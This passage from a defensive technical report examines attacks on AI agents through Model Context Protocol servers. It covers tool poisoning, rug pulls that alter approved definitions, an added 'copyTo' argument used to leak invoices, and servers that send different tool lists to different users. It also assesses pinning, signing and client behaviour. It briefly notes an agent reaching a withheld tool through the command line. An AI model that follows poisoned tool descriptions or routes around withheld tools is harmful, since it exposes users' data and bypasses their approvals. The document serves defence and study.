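Scanners automate parts of this work. Some connect to a running server and examine its tool definitions, while others search the source code. Two studies that used scanners reached very different conclusions about how common tool poisoning is.

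The *Balkanization* review repeats a figure of 5.5% of 1,899 servers from *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper's abstract gives the two numbers together, but the method described in the 2025 version shows that the 5.5% is four of 73 servers. The researchers collected 1,899 servers and kept the 583 with at least ten stars on GitHub, the site where developers publish code. They then drew a random sample of 83 to test with mcp-scan, a scanner from Invariant Labs, which worked on 73. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%.

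Kraishan's census found no overt poisoning in 14,353 servers, which gives an upper limit of 0.027% on its prevalence. But the scanner looked for poisoning only in tool definitions it could recover from source code, and it recovered them from 4,238 of 13,051 repositories. Counting only those repositories raises the upper limit to about 0.09%, still far below 5.5%.

| | Hasan and colleagues | Kraishan |
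|---|---|---|
| Source of the servers | GitHub projects with at least ten stars, March 2025 | Official MCP registry, August 2026 |
| What the scanner read | Definitions sent by running servers | Definitions recovered from source code |
| What counted as poisoning | Whatever mcp-scan flagged | Four patterns, covering such things as orders to ignore earlier instructions or conceal actions |
| Number examined for poisoning | 73 servers | 69,027 definitions from 4,238 repositories |
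| Result | Four "potential" cases | None |

If the rate of 5.5% held in the census, Kraishan's scanner should have found over 200 affected repositories. Chance can't explain such a gap, and the different choice of servers probably can't explain all of it. The two scanners were probably counting different things. Hasan and colleagues report alerts, which can be false. A test on the website AppSec Santa gives some idea of how often. Its author ran two scanners on 33 servers in April 2026 and judged only six of 27 pattern alerts to be genuine. Ordinary tool descriptions contain instructions, which a simple rule can mistake for an attack.

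Kraishan's patterns could instead miss disguised instructions, because they exclude defensive wording and look for phrases like those in published attacks. Overt poisoning is probably much rarer than 5.5%, but neither study shows how common disguised poisoning is.

A single scanner's accuracy can also vary widely by type of alert. Kraishan checked 294 alerts of other types by hand and found that 56% were genuine. The share was 93% for software dependencies without a fixed version, but 17% for command injection, a flaw that lets outsiders run commands. Raw counts from different scanners are therefore hard to compare.

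A clean scan means only that the server didn't match that scanner's rules. Shi and colleagues ran several scanners on 197 confirmed mismatches between description and code. Snyk's Agent Scan flagged 50, MCP-Shield flagged 21, and the general code scanners Bandit and Semgrep flagged 34 and 5. None of these products is meant to find such mismatches, so the misses aren't really failures. Hasan and colleagues found by hand that one server in their sample required access to the user's entire disk and another had automatic approval switched on for sensitive operations. mcp-scan had missed both because it reads only tool descriptions.

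### Checking the publisher

Checking Postmark's own list of tools would have exposed postmark-mcp, and the same check is worth making for any server that carries a company's name. Some evidence suggests that official servers are also better built. A general code scanner found security weaknesses in 42 of the 583 servers that Hasan and colleagues examined, but in none of the 61 that companies maintain for their own products.

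Popularity is a much weaker signal. In Kraishan's census, the number of stars had almost no correlation with the number of security findings. The most popular tenth of servers did have the lowest rate of serious findings, at 7.5%, but the second-least popular tenth had the highest, at 18.6%, and the tenths between them showed no clear trend. Recent maintenance and a declared licence did not predict fewer serious findings either.

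These results concern careless security, such as servers that anyone on the network can use without logging in. They don't show whether popular or official publishers are less likely to attack their users. Confirming the publisher's identity rules out an impostor, but a known publisher can still turn dishonest or lose control of the server.

### Who should do the review

A user knows what the task requires and can see the definitions that the server sends to their account. But few users will read source code, and those who approve tools all day tend to stop reading the dialogs. An administrator can do the whole review once for many people, save the raw definitions and restrict everyone to the reviewed version. But a remote server could show the administrator a clean definition and send staff a different one, so the definitions that ordinary accounts receive are worth comparing too.

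An app directory can review a tool for many more people and withdraw it from all of them at once. How much this protects users depends on what happens after the review. OpenAI's directory, as described earlier, holds back changed definitions but not changed code. The official MCP registry offers less protection because it doesn't store tool definitions. Kraishan found none in its 72,606 version records.

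Hasan and colleagues describe how two independent directories checked servers in 2025. Glama's staff tried each server in an isolated virtual machine and scanned the software packages it depended on. Smithery analysed the code automatically and proposed fixes such as adding missing packages. According to Hasan and colleagues, neither process would catch tool poisoning.

An administrator can conclude little from a directory listing without knowing the directory's rules. Before relying on any directory, including those of Anthropic and Microsoft, the administrator should find out whether users receive the approved tool definition or the server's current one, and which changes the developer must submit for review.

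Even a thorough review covers only the tool as it is that day, and both Deadbugz and postmark-mcp worked normally at first. Change is also normal, and half of the registry's servers with more than one version had altered what they advertised. Approval is valid only for the definition and code the reviewer examined, and the client can enforce that limit only if it has an exact record of both.

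## Recording exactly what was approved

A pin is a stored fingerprint of something a reviewer approved, such as a tool definition or a software package. The client compares the pin with what the server presents later and can withhold a tool that no longer matches. This works without the server's cooperation, and the client doesn't have to judge whether a change is harmful.

### Pinning a definition step by step

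Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, a proposed security layer for the protocol, describes pinning in detail. Apart from its signature checks, the procedure has four steps:

1. The client puts the definition into a standard form. Two copies of the same JSON can differ in spacing or field order, and JavaScript and Python even write the number 1.0 differently. Sharif uses the standard RFC 8785, which sorts fields by name, removes the spaces between them and fixes the number format.
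2. The client computes a cryptographic hash of the result. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a text of any length into 64 hexadecimal characters. A one-letter edit produces a completely different hash, and nobody has found two texts that share one.
3. The client stores the hash under the server's web address and the tool's name.
4. On each later connection, the client repeats the first two steps and compares the new hash with the stored one.

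Deadbugz changed its descriptions mid-session, so comparing hashes after every `tools/list` response is safer than comparing them only on each connection. If the hashes differ, Sharif lets the client alert the user, reject the tool, or accept the new definition and update the pin. Automatic acceptance offers no protection, and Sharif recommends against it at the two strictest security levels.

*SPEC Tool Signing v1*, another scheme based on RFC 8785, notes that the standard leaves characters unchanged. A pin therefore detects an invisible character or a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one, which a person comparing two descriptions on screen would probably miss.

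The pins themselves need protection, because a malicious local server often runs with the user's privileges and could edit a pin file in the user's home folder. The free pinning program mcpseal writes its hashes to a lock file that developers commit to their code repository, where an edit is easier to notice.

### Choosing which fields to hash

Suppose a reviewer approves `find_invoice`, the invoice tool described earlier, and its server then makes four changes:

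- It sends `description` before `name`. The meaning stays the same.
- It rewords the end of the description from "any question about an amount owed" to "any question about money". The model may now call the tool in many more conversations.
- It adds an optional argument, `copyTo`, which takes an email address. A hostile web page could now persuade the model to send invoices to a stranger.
- It changes the annotation `readOnlyHint` to false. The server now declares that the tool may alter data, which the reviewer never agreed to.

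Pinning programs differ in which of these changes they would detect. According to Ameur and colleagues, the scanner mcp-scan hashed only the description. ai-tool-guard's *MCP Drift Detection* hashes only the input schema. mcpseal and Sharif's proposal both cover the name, description and input schema. Vercel's AI SDK, a kit for building agents, has an optional function that hashes the description, input schema and title, according to the source code published by Socket.

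| What the client hashes | Fields reordered | Description reworded | Argument added | Annotation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server's raw text | False alarm | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Description only (mcp-scan) | No alarm | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Input schema only (ai-tool-guard) | No alarm | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| Name, description and input schema (mcpseal, Sharif) | No alarm | Detected | Detected | Missed |
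| Description, input schema and title (Vercel's AI SDK) | No alarm | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| The whole definition in standard form | No alarm | Detected | Detected | Detected |

FastMCP's *Tool Fingerprinting*, a guide for server developers, does not define a single "contract hash" because different applications need different fields. Hashing only some fields makes sense for a program that just routes calls and needs to know whether their format has changed. But the record of an approval should cover everything the reviewer read, which means the whole tool definition.

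A developer can also stop fetching definitions from the server. Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* introduces a program that copies a server's definitions into the agent's code, where they stay fixed until the developer regenerates them.

### The partial pin in mcp-scan

mcp-scan's pinning detected only changes to a tool's main description, although OffSecML, a wiki on machine-learning security, described it as a way to prevent rug pulls by detecting changes to tools. When Ameur and colleagues ran version 0.4.2 against their test server, which changed a tool's input schema but not its description, the scanner gave no warning.

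The gap probably also allowed tool poisoning, because an attacker could have put new instructions in the descriptions inside the input schema without changing the tool's main description.

mcp-scan also used MD5, an old hash function for which researchers can construct two different inputs with the same hash. An attacker who wrote both descriptions could in principle prepare a harmless one and a harmful one that match. This would take some skill, and editing the input schema was much easier.

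The developers removed pinning in version 0.4.6, apparently without a direct replacement. The scanner is now called Snyk Agent Scan. Snyk's documentation from May 2026 describes a scan for known threats, a command that prints tool descriptions, and a background mode that repeats the scan at intervals and reports to a central service. All three examine a tool's current content, and the documentation doesn't mention comparing it with an approved copy. Users who relied on pinning therefore need another program, such as mcpseal or a gateway. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a program that sits between agents and servers, includes detecting changed schemas.

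### What a full record holds

A hash can reveal that a definition has changed, but it cannot show which words are different. The record should therefore include the full text as well. It also needs to identify the program behind the definition:

| Part of the record | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Every field of the definition, with a hash of the whole | Any change in what the server declares |
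| The launch command, including arguments and environment variables | A new command under an approved name, as in MCPoison |
| The package's exact version and a hash of its files | A new release, such as postmark-mcp 1.0.16, or different files under the same version number |
| The versions and hashes of the libraries that the package uses | A compromised library inside an unchanged package |
| The full address of a remote server | A configuration that now points to someone else's server |
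| The reviewer, the date and the account used | Differences between what the reviewer and other users receive |

The client should check the launch command and the package before it starts a local server to request tool definitions. Snyk warns that its scanner has to run the commands in a configuration file to get these definitions.

A local server has no web address to identify it, so Ameur and colleagues' prototype uses a hash of the launch command together with the name the server reports. If either changes, the prototype suspends all of that server's tools. The name alone would be weak evidence, because any server can report any name.

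A version number without a hash is also a weak record of what was approved. The official MCP registry's rules forbid changing a version's number or other metadata after publication, but this fixes only the registry's entry. A remote server can still run new code under the old number. Even a local package whose files never change may behave differently if it depends on an outside service.

### ETDI: signed and versioned definitions

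A pin records what one client received, and a signature adds evidence of who produced it. The developer signs a definition with a private key, and clients use the matching public key to check that the text has not changed since.

In ETDI, the proposal by Bhatt and colleagues, the developer signs the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions together. The client rejects the tool if the signature is invalid. It then looks up the version that the user approved:

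- If the version number is higher, the client asks for approval again.
- If the number is the same but the hash is different, the client reports possible tampering and also asks again.
- If the number is lower, the client follows its own policy, which may be to allow, warn or block.

If a tool's version number is lower than the approved one, blocking it seems the safest policy. A signature on an old release remains valid, so an attacker could otherwise bring back a version with a known flaw.

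An extended form of ETDI uses OAuth, the standard behind most "sign in with" buttons. An identity provider issues a token for each version of a tool, and the token lists the tool's permissions, which OAuth calls scopes. A tool that needs more permissions must have a new version and a new approval. If a tool turns out to be harmful, the provider can revoke its token centrally, which isn't possible with a pin on one user's machine.

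Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests its backend accepts. A change to the contract would then require a new version. But a server can change its code without changing its contract. The malicious wallpaper program in their example would still have a valid signed definition, and ETDI would not prompt for a new approval. OAuth scopes wouldn't necessarily help either, because a program on the user's machine can often read files without a token.

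ETDI has had little testing. Bhatt and colleagues published demonstration code but no measurements of how well it stops attacks, how much it slows an agent or how users respond to the prompts. ETDI also requires developers to sign their tools and clients to check the signatures, and there is little evidence so far that either have adopted it.

### Attested server admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that signs information about a server instead of its tool definitions. The company Enclawed built the system so its agent could use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive.

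A server publishes a short signed document that lists its identity, publisher and version, and the most sensitive level of data it may handle. Before the first call, the client checks the signature against a list of trusted keys, which it can lock at startup. The client also blocks calls to any tool that isn't on its list of permitted tools for that server. It logs these decisions, and each log entry includes a hash of the previous one so that later tampering is detectable.

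The list of permitted tools keeps out any tool the server adds later, such as one for deleting a mailbox. But it identifies tools only by name, and the signed document contains no tool definitions. A permitted tool could therefore gain a new description or argument and remain permitted. Metere acknowledges this and leaves it to a separate monitoring program, which would pin each tool when it first encounters that tool after the server is admitted.

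Metere has tested the system more thoroughly than Bhatt and colleagues tested ETDI. All 48 automated tests passed, and the system rejected 27,025 false tool names and 14,378 forged documents that a language model had generated. These rejections were largely to be expected, because the system accepts only exact names and the model had no signing key. The tests revealed one flaw, since corrected, in how an earlier version tied a document to a particular server. In a live run with Google's Gmail server, the client sent a permitted call and blocked a forbidden one. None of the tests covered a tool that changes after admission.

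According to Metere, Enclawed uses the system in its own products, but public servers don't yet publish the signed document. For Google's servers, the client skips the document check and relies on a configuration file that Enclawed itself signed.

### Proposals for the protocol itself

In October 2026, the Model Context Protocol's index of formal proposals (SEPs) listed no accepted or final proposal that covered signing, hashing or versioning tool definitions.

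The most relevant open proposal is probably SEP-1766, which would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash of every tool. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026) listed SEP-1766 and SEP-1575 as active proposals in March. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) reports that SEP-1766 was still undecided on 1 May 2026, and explains why the MCP Hangar team chose to build the feature into its gateway early. A published hash would protect users only if the client also computed the hash itself, because a dishonest server could send the old hash with a new definition.

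Metere's paper lists submission to the protocol's maintainers as future work, although its acknowledgements mention a companion proposal numbered 2809. Sharif published *MCPS* as an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, a standards body. Sharif renewed the draft in August 2026, and it will expire in February 2027 unless renewed again.

An organisation that wants pinning now therefore has to choose a client or gateway that provides it.

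### Trusting the first version

Many pinning programs record the first definition they receive and treat it as approved. Security engineers call this trust on first use. It protects against later changes but not against a tool that was harmful from the start. For example, pinning Invariant Labs' addition tool would have recorded its poisoned description as the approved one.

An organisation that adds pinning to servers already in use has the same problem, because a rug pull may have happened before the first pin. The problem can also return if someone deletes the pin file or reinstalls the client.

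A server can exploit trust on first use by renaming a tool. If the client stores pins by server and tool name, it treats the renamed tool as new and accepts it without checking it against a pin. The client should therefore treat every unknown name as a change that needs approval. ai-tool-guard reports unpinned tools, and Vercel's function lists tools that the server has added or removed.

MCP Hangar rejected automatic pinning of tools on first sight because it considered this a security risk. Instead, an administrator has to approve each new hash. This is safer if the administrator reads the definition behind the hash, but hardly safer otherwise.

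### Valid signatures on harmful tools

Sharif states that a signature proves who wrote a tool but not that the tool is safe. A malicious developer can sign a poisoned definition. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 with the same key as the 15 releases before it, and every signature would have been valid.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) makes the same point about signed packages. The signature covers all the code in a release, including any hidden routine or compromised library, so an honest developer who updates to a compromised library will sign that too.

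Signatures are most useful against an outsider who breaks into a server or impersonates its developer. If the developer keeps the private key on a different machine, the intruder cannot sign a new definition, but can still change what the server does under the old one.

### Code that the client cannot see

The client can hash the files of a local server before running them. With a remote server, it can pin the address and the definitions, but it has no access to the code. Any version number or hash the server reports for its code is just a claim by the operator.

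Special hardware may eventually offer a partial solution. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a system that handles tool calls in a sealed part of a computer that the operator cannot inspect. It produces a signed record of which tools ran and how the security policy treated each call, which anyone can check without trusting the operator. This approach could pin a remote server's code only if the record also identified the exact code and the operator agreed to run the server on such hardware. Even then, the sealed code could send data to an ordinary service outside.

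### Different lists for different users

Pinning does not expose a server that sends different definitions to different users. Each user's pin matches as long as that user keeps receiving the same definitions, so no client raises an alarm.

A public log could expose this. Certificate Transparency, which *Right to History* (2026) describes, already does something similar for the certificates that identify websites. Its logs only accept additions and use a structure called a Merkle tree. The log's operator hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. The operator can prove that an entry is in a log of a million by supplying only about 20 hashes. Another type of proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains all the old entries.

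*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies this structure to signed MCP manifests. It notes that a rewritten log can be detected only if someone keeps copies of the roots elsewhere.

To expose split lists, clients would have to reject any definition that came without proof that it was in the log. An attacker could then poison one user's tool only by publishing the poisoned text or by showing that user a false version of the log. *VCT* (2026) explains that clients can detect a false version by comparing their roots.

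Such a log would make an attack visible but not prevent it, so someone would have to read the entries. A server may also have legitimate reasons to show users different tools, such as offering more to an administrator than to other staff. Companies may not want to publish the definitions of internal tools, and if they published only hashes, outsiders could not check the text. The official registry cannot currently serve as this log because it does not store tool definitions.

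An organisation can compare pins from several staff accounts. This could have exposed Deadbugz, because a colleague who had made fewer than three calls would still have received the clean descriptions. The comparison would not detect a server that sent the same poisoned list to everyone in the organisation and a clean one to outsiders.

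## Noticing a change when the tool list is updated

A pin is useful only if the client compares it with a current copy of the tool list. Under the protocol, the server can prompt the client to fetch a new copy by sending a notification that the list has changed or, since July 2026, by setting an expiry time on the list. A dishonest server operator therefore controls both signals, and neither is a security check. The main danger is that the client accepts the new list without comparing it with what the user approved.

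### Why honest servers change their lists

Many servers change their lists to save space. The model has to read every definition it receives, and a user with several servers may have dozens of tools irrelevant to the current task. A server can instead start with one or two tools and add the rest when the agent needs them. *tools/listChanged Is a Bug, Not a Feature*, a developer's blog post, describes a server called Dictator that does this. It offers only a setup tool, `occupy`, until the project has a Dictator configuration file, and then offers three working tools. The post also mentions that a server can improve safety by holding back destructive tools until it has confirmed that the project is under version control.

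A tool list can also change with the user's permissions. Some servers offer only a login tool until the user signs in, then add the tools the account may use. The current specification explicitly allows a list to depend on the permissions sent with a request.

Ameur and colleagues also counted 907 new tools across 565 pairs of successive releases. A remote server's tool list can change without the user installing anything. Glama's *Dynamic Tool Updates* describes a server that offers an organisation's automated decision services as tools. The server adds a tool when the organisation deploys a service, removes it when the organisation withdraws the service, and updates the tool's definition when the service's inputs change.

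Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol specification has prohibited a server's tool list from differing between connections or changing as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. Read literally, this rules out a tool like `occupy` if calling it makes other tools appear. But the protocol's own Python documentation has an example in which calling `enable_reports` adds a tool and notifies every client that asked to hear about such changes. The rule may therefore be meant to prohibit only lists that differ between connections.

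Deadbugz changed its descriptions after each client's third call, which this rule prohibits. A malicious operator will ignore the rule, but a defender can still use it. If two connections with the same credentials receive different lists at the same moment, the server is following an older version of the protocol, being updated, faulty or hostile.

### The notification up to November 2025

The capability behind the list-changed notification dates from the protocol's first version in November 2024. Under the specifications up to Model Context Protocol's November 2025 version, the exchange has four steps:

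1. A server that offers tools must declare this to the client. It can add `listChanged: true`, which means that it will send a notification when its list changes.
2. The client sends `tools/list` and receives the definitions.
3. When the list changes, a server that declared `listChanged` should send the notification.
4. The client sends `tools/list` again and receives the updated definitions.

The notification is very short:

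```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/tools/list_changed"
}
```

Step 3 is a recommendation ("SHOULD" in the specifications), not a requirement ("MUST"). Model Context Protocol's *ToolListChangedNotification* says that in these versions the server may send the message without an earlier request from the client. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolsCapability* says the message covers tools that the server adds, removes or modifies, so a reworded description counts as a change even if every tool keeps its name.

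The November 2025 text shows the client's part in step 4 in a diagram but doesn't require or recommend it. The Dictator post says clients "SHOULD" refresh their lists, but in the passage it quotes, that word applies to servers. A reply to the feature request *MCP* on Cursor's forum correctly notes that the rule for clients is missing and suggests adding one.

### The notification since July 2026

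The version of 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake and the session. Each request now carries everything the server needs, so any of a service's machines can answer it, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in its release announcement. A server can therefore no longer assume that a client is listening. The client has to ask for notifications, and Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) sets out how:

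1. The client sends a `subscriptions/listen` request with `toolsListChanged: true`. The server keeps its response open as a stream.
2. The server must first send an acknowledgement that lists the types of notification it has agreed to send. The client should check this list, because the server leaves out any type it doesn't support.
3. When its tools change, a server that declared `listChanged` should send the notification on the stream. The message now also carries the ID of the client's request.
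4. The client sends `tools/list` again.

A server that deliberately closes the stream should send a final response. If the stream breaks without one, the client may reconnect. The July version also removed the mechanism for redelivering missed messages over HTTP, according to Model Context Protocol's list of changes. A client can therefore miss a notification while its stream is down, so it is safer to fetch the tool list again after every reconnection.

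| Step | Up to November 2025 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Server declares `listChanged` | Optional | Optional |
| Client asks for notifications | Not needed | Needed to receive any |
| Server acknowledges the request | Does not apply | Required |
| Server sends the notification after a change | Recommended if it declared `listChanged` | Recommended if it declared `listChanged` and the client asked |
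| Client fetches the new list | Shown only in a diagram | Recommended when it next needs the list |
| Server states how long the list stays fresh | Does not apply | Required |
| Client asks the user to approve the change | No rule | No rule |

### How long and how widely a client may keep a list

Model Context Protocol's proposal for caching gives two reasons for adding a second mechanism: many web services have trouble keeping streams open, and a simple server whose tools rarely change gains little from supporting them. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* now requires every complete response to `tools/list` to include two fields.

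`ttlMs` is the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the list as fresh, starting when it receives the list. The value 300000 means five minutes, and 0 means that the list is stale at once. The client uses a simple test:

```
fresh while: now < time received + ttlMs
```

`cacheScope` is either `public` or `private`. Any client or shared gateway may store a public list and give it to any user, but may reuse a private list only for requests with the same authorisation, such as the same access token.

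The expiry time is a hint, and the server may change its tools sooner. Once that time has passed, the client should fetch the list again when it next needs it, but should not use the expiry time to schedule background checks. It may fetch earlier if it suspects a change, such as after an unexpected error from a tool call. It may also keep using an expired list if the fetch fails. A notification makes a stored list stale immediately.

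According to the caching proposal, a very long expiry time poses minimal security risk because clients can ignore the hint. This seems right for rug pulls, since a client with an old list gives the model the definition that the user approved. A long expiry time does more harm when an honest developer corrects a dangerous description, because the correction arrives late. A hostile operator might prefer an expiry time of 0, which is a hint to fetch the list every time the client needs it and gives the operator much of the benefit of sending a notification.

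If a server uses `cacheScope` to mark a poisoned tool list as public, a company gateway that fetches the list for one employee may then serve it to everyone. But the gateway is also a convenient place to compare the list with the approved copy once for the whole company, and sharing one copy makes it harder for the server to poison one chosen user.

Long tool lists arrive in several pages, each with its own expiry time. If the server changes its tools between two page requests, the client may receive some tools twice or miss others. A client that needs a consistent list should start again from the first page. Otherwise it could compare its pins with a mixture of old and new definitions.

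### What the message leaves out

The notification that a tool list has changed does not identify the tool or the change. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, part of the documentation for the official TypeScript SDK, a developer changes a tool's description from "Run the weekly report" to "Run the weekly report and email it", then disables the tool. The SDK sends the same message both times. The edit could mean that the report now leaves the company, whereas disabling the tool removes a risk. The client can tell the two changes apart only by fetching the list and comparing it with an older copy.

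The message also has no version number, no reason for the change, and no field for requesting consent. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but its rules for tools don't recommend asking for approval again when a definition changes. A client that fetches a new list and passes it straight to the model is therefore following the specification.

Changing only a tool's code normally doesn't trigger a notification. In a GitHub discussion, *Using notifications/tools/list_changed*, a developer had seen notifications only after changes to names, parameters or descriptions, and asked whether editing a tool's internal logic would also trigger one. The TypeScript kit sends a notification when a developer registers, updates, enables, disables or removes a tool through the kit. A developer can also send one manually after changing the code, but the client would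 then fetch the same list it already had.

Several quick edits can produce a burst of messages, and a client that responded to each would make many unnecessary requests. The TypeScript client kit waits 300 milliseconds by default to combine the messages, according to *feat(example): add tool list changed notification example* by Nishant-Chaudhary5338. This delay hardly matters for security if the client checks the list before the model uses it.

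### Whether the notification is the weak point

The notification is not the weakness behind rug pulls in the middle of a session, such as the one in Deadbugz, because clients can't solve most of the problem by ignoring it.

A server can change its tools without sending the list-changed notification. Some honest operators omit it because they haven't written the feature yet. GitLab's work item for its own MCP server, *Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint*, describes the notification as a feature its developers still needed to add. A hostile operator can leave it out on purpose. The WhatsApp attack didn't need the notification because Cursor fetched the changed description at the second launch.

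A client that ignores the `tools/list_changed` notification doesn't get the new list until its next fetch, which often happens when the user restarts the client or the server. The code editor Zed worked this way until Sørnes and Zubiaga, in *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, made it reload tools automatically. The delay has some value, because the model keeps reading the approved description for the rest of the session, but the server can run its new code immediately. The next session starts with the new description, and in products that save approvals by name, the old approval still applies.

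The notification lets a hostile operator choose when the new text arrives. A client can remove this advantage by comparing every new list with the approved copy and withholding any tool that differs before the list reaches the model. The notification then helps the defender by prompting an earlier comparison.

The comparison need not slow the agent much. Ameur and colleagues' prototype sits between the client and a local server, hides suspended tools from the model and refuses calls to them. It added about 1.1 milliseconds to each list request. Applying their rule for which changes need approval took longer, with a median of 22 milliseconds for each changed tool and over ten seconds in the worst case.

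### A timeline with a five-minute cache

Suppose a user has approved `find_invoice` and the client receives the server's tool list at 10:00 with a `ttlMs` of 300000 (five minutes). At 10:01 the operator installs new code that sends a copy of every invoice to an outside address. At 10:02 the operator adds the argument `copyTo` to the tool's definition. The client compares each list it fetches with the approved copy and withholds any tool that has changed.

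| Time | What happens | Without a notification | With a notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The client fetches the list | It matches the approved copy | It matches the approved copy |
| 10:01 | **The behaviour changes** | The client cannot know | The client cannot know |
| 10:02 | The definition changes | The client still uses its stored list | **The client fetches the new list, finds `copyTo` and withholds the tool** |
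| 10:03 | The model needs an invoice | The call runs and the invoice leaks | The model cannot call the tool |
| 10:05 | The first list expires | Nothing happens, because the client doesn't need the list yet | The client already has a newer list |
| 10:08 | The client next needs the list | **The client fetches it, finds `copyTo` and withholds the tool** | The client fetches the list again and still withholds the tool |

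The notification cuts the delay between the change in behaviour and its discovery from seven minutes to one. Without it, discovery can take longer than the five-minute cache lifetime, because the client replaces an expired list only when it next needs one. A call at 10:01:30 would leak an invoice with or without the notification.

If the client accepts new lists without comparing them, the notification exposes the user earlier instead of protecting them. The model can start to use `copyTo` at 10:02 with the notification, but only at 10:08 without it.

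### What eight products do with a changed list

Ameur and colleagues' survey of 30 September 2026 suggests that few clients make this comparison. Their test server changed its file-reading tool and sent a list-changed notification. Each client they ran then fetched the new list and called the tool with a value that only the new input schema allowed.

| Product and version | Evidence | Response to the changed tool |
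|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK 1.31.0 | Run, and source code read | Passed the new list only to an optional handler, made no comparison and sent the call |
| MCP Python SDK 2.2.0 and 1.27.0 | Run, and source code read | Passed the notification only to a handler that the developer supplies, and sent the call |
| Vercel AI SDK 7.0.123 | Run, and source code read | Gave no warning by default, but an optional check reported the tool as changed |
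| VS Code 1.139.1 | Source code read | Keeps the approval, because the tool's identifier comes from its name |
| Claude Code 2.1.285 | Documentation | Fetches the new list, and its permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop 2.16120.0 | Documentation | Could not be determined |
| Cursor 3.22 | Documentation | Could not be determined |
| mcp-scan 0.4.2 | Run, and source code read | Gave no warning, because it compared only the description |

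The evidence is strongest for the three SDKs, which are kits for building clients. By default, they don't compare an updated tool list with the previous one, though a finished client built with them may. The evidence on the four finished clients is weaker because Ameur and colleagues didn't run any of them.

According to Anthropic's documentation, if Claude Code requests a new tool list and the request fails, it keeps the old list until a later request succeeds. With servers that use the July 2026 version of the protocol, Claude Code normally holds a notification stream open and reopens the stream when it closes, within limits. If the stream keeps closing within ten seconds, Claude Code tries three more times and then stops for that connection. If the stream lasts longer but Claude Code has had to reopen it five times in an hour, which can happen with some cloud hosts, it waits about six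 hours before trying again.

During that wait, Claude Code keeps using the last list it fetched, and it apparently does not fetch the list again just because `ttlMs` has run out. An afternoon without notifications is therefore poor evidence that a server has not changed. The user can get a newer list at any time by reconnecting the server from the `/mcp` panel.

Claude Code can also store a remote server's tool list between sessions. Anthropic is introducing this feature gradually, and users can turn it on or off. When it is on, Claude Code loads the stored definitions at startup and connects to the server only when the model first calls one of its tools. The model may therefore choose a tool based on a description that is hours old, while the server runs its current code.

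### Vercel's drift detection

Vercel's AI SDK was the only surveyed product that detected the test server's change. The check consists of two functions that Vercel added in version 7.0.19, and Socket shows their source code. `fingerprintTools` produces a hash for each tool. `detectToolDrift` compares the current hashes with a saved set and returns the names of the tools that the server has added, removed or changed. If a server altered `find_invoice` and added a tool called `export_all`, the result would be:

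```json
{
  "added": ["export_all"],
  "removed": [],
  "changed": ["find_invoice"]
}
```

A renamed tool appears under both "removed" and "added". The code also handles new tools with names such as `constructor`. Every ordinary JavaScript object has a built-in property with that name, so a careless comparison could confuse the two.

According to comments in the code, developers should save the first set of hashes when a person has reviewed the tools, and the application is responsible for storing the hashes and responding to changes. A careful application would run both functions after every fetch and withhold added or changed tools until someone has looked at them.

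Vercel's approach is sensible for a developer kit, since an internal test tool and a payment tool may need different responses. But it doesn't protect users if the developer hasn't heard of it, and users can't easily see whether a finished application runs the check.

### Complaints about clients that ignore the notification

Developers who write about the notification mostly complain that clients ignore it. In the Dictator post, the author asks Claude Code to check an article, and the model calls `occupy`. The server sends the notification, but Claude Code does not fetch the new list. The tools are missing, so the model runs Dictator from the command line instead. The working tools appear only after the author reconnects the server by hand.

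A February 2026 update to the post reports that Claude Code has handled the notification since version 2.1.0. Two other agents, Crush and Opencode, also handled it by that February. OpenAI had closed the author's proposed fix for its coding agent, Codex, because it accepted outside code only by invitation. Codex may have changed since then.

The request on Cursor's forum describes the same fault in Cursor's command-line agent, where new tools stayed unavailable until the user restarted the session. An early reply in the GitHub discussion confirmed that Claude Desktop did not support the notification at the time. None of these reports shows how the current versions behave, and the survey left that question unresolved for Cursor and Claude Desktop.

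The complaints concern lost features and wasted space in the model's context, and the proposed remedies contain no security check. The Dictator post suggests a handler of a few lines that requests the new list and makes its tools available at once. This would fix the reported fault, but it would also bring any poisoned description into the session immediately. A developer who adds such a handler should compare the new list with the old one before making its tools available.

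As a workaround, one reply on Cursor's forum suggests that server developers provide every tool from the start and mark those the user can't use yet. This takes up more of the model's context, but the list stays the same and a reviewer can read all of it before approving anything. An organisation that needs predictable agents may prefer such servers even when its client handles notifications correctly.

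Withholding a changed tool may not stop an agent that can run commands from reaching the same program, as the model's detour through the command line suggests.

### A harmless test

Readers can test their own client with a small local server that handles no real data. The forum request outlines one with two tools, `trigger_refresh` and `hello_world`. The version below also changes the description of an approved tool. It uses the official TypeScript kit and omits the standard code for starting a local server:

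```ts
const reply = (text) => async () => ({
  content: [{ type: 'text', text }]
});

const hello = server.registerTool(
  'hello_world',
  { description: 'Return a greeting. Version 1.' },
  reply('Hello')
);

server.registerTool(
  'trigger_refresh',
  { description: 'Change the tool list for a test.' },
  async () => {
    hello.update({ description: 'Return a greeting. Version 2.' });
    server.registerTool(
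      'hello_again',
      { description: 'Return another greeting.' },
      reply('Hello again')
    );
    return { content: [{ type: 'text', text: 'List changed' }] };
  }
);
```

The kit sends the notifications automatically. The server should also log the requests it receives to a file, unless the client already logs them.

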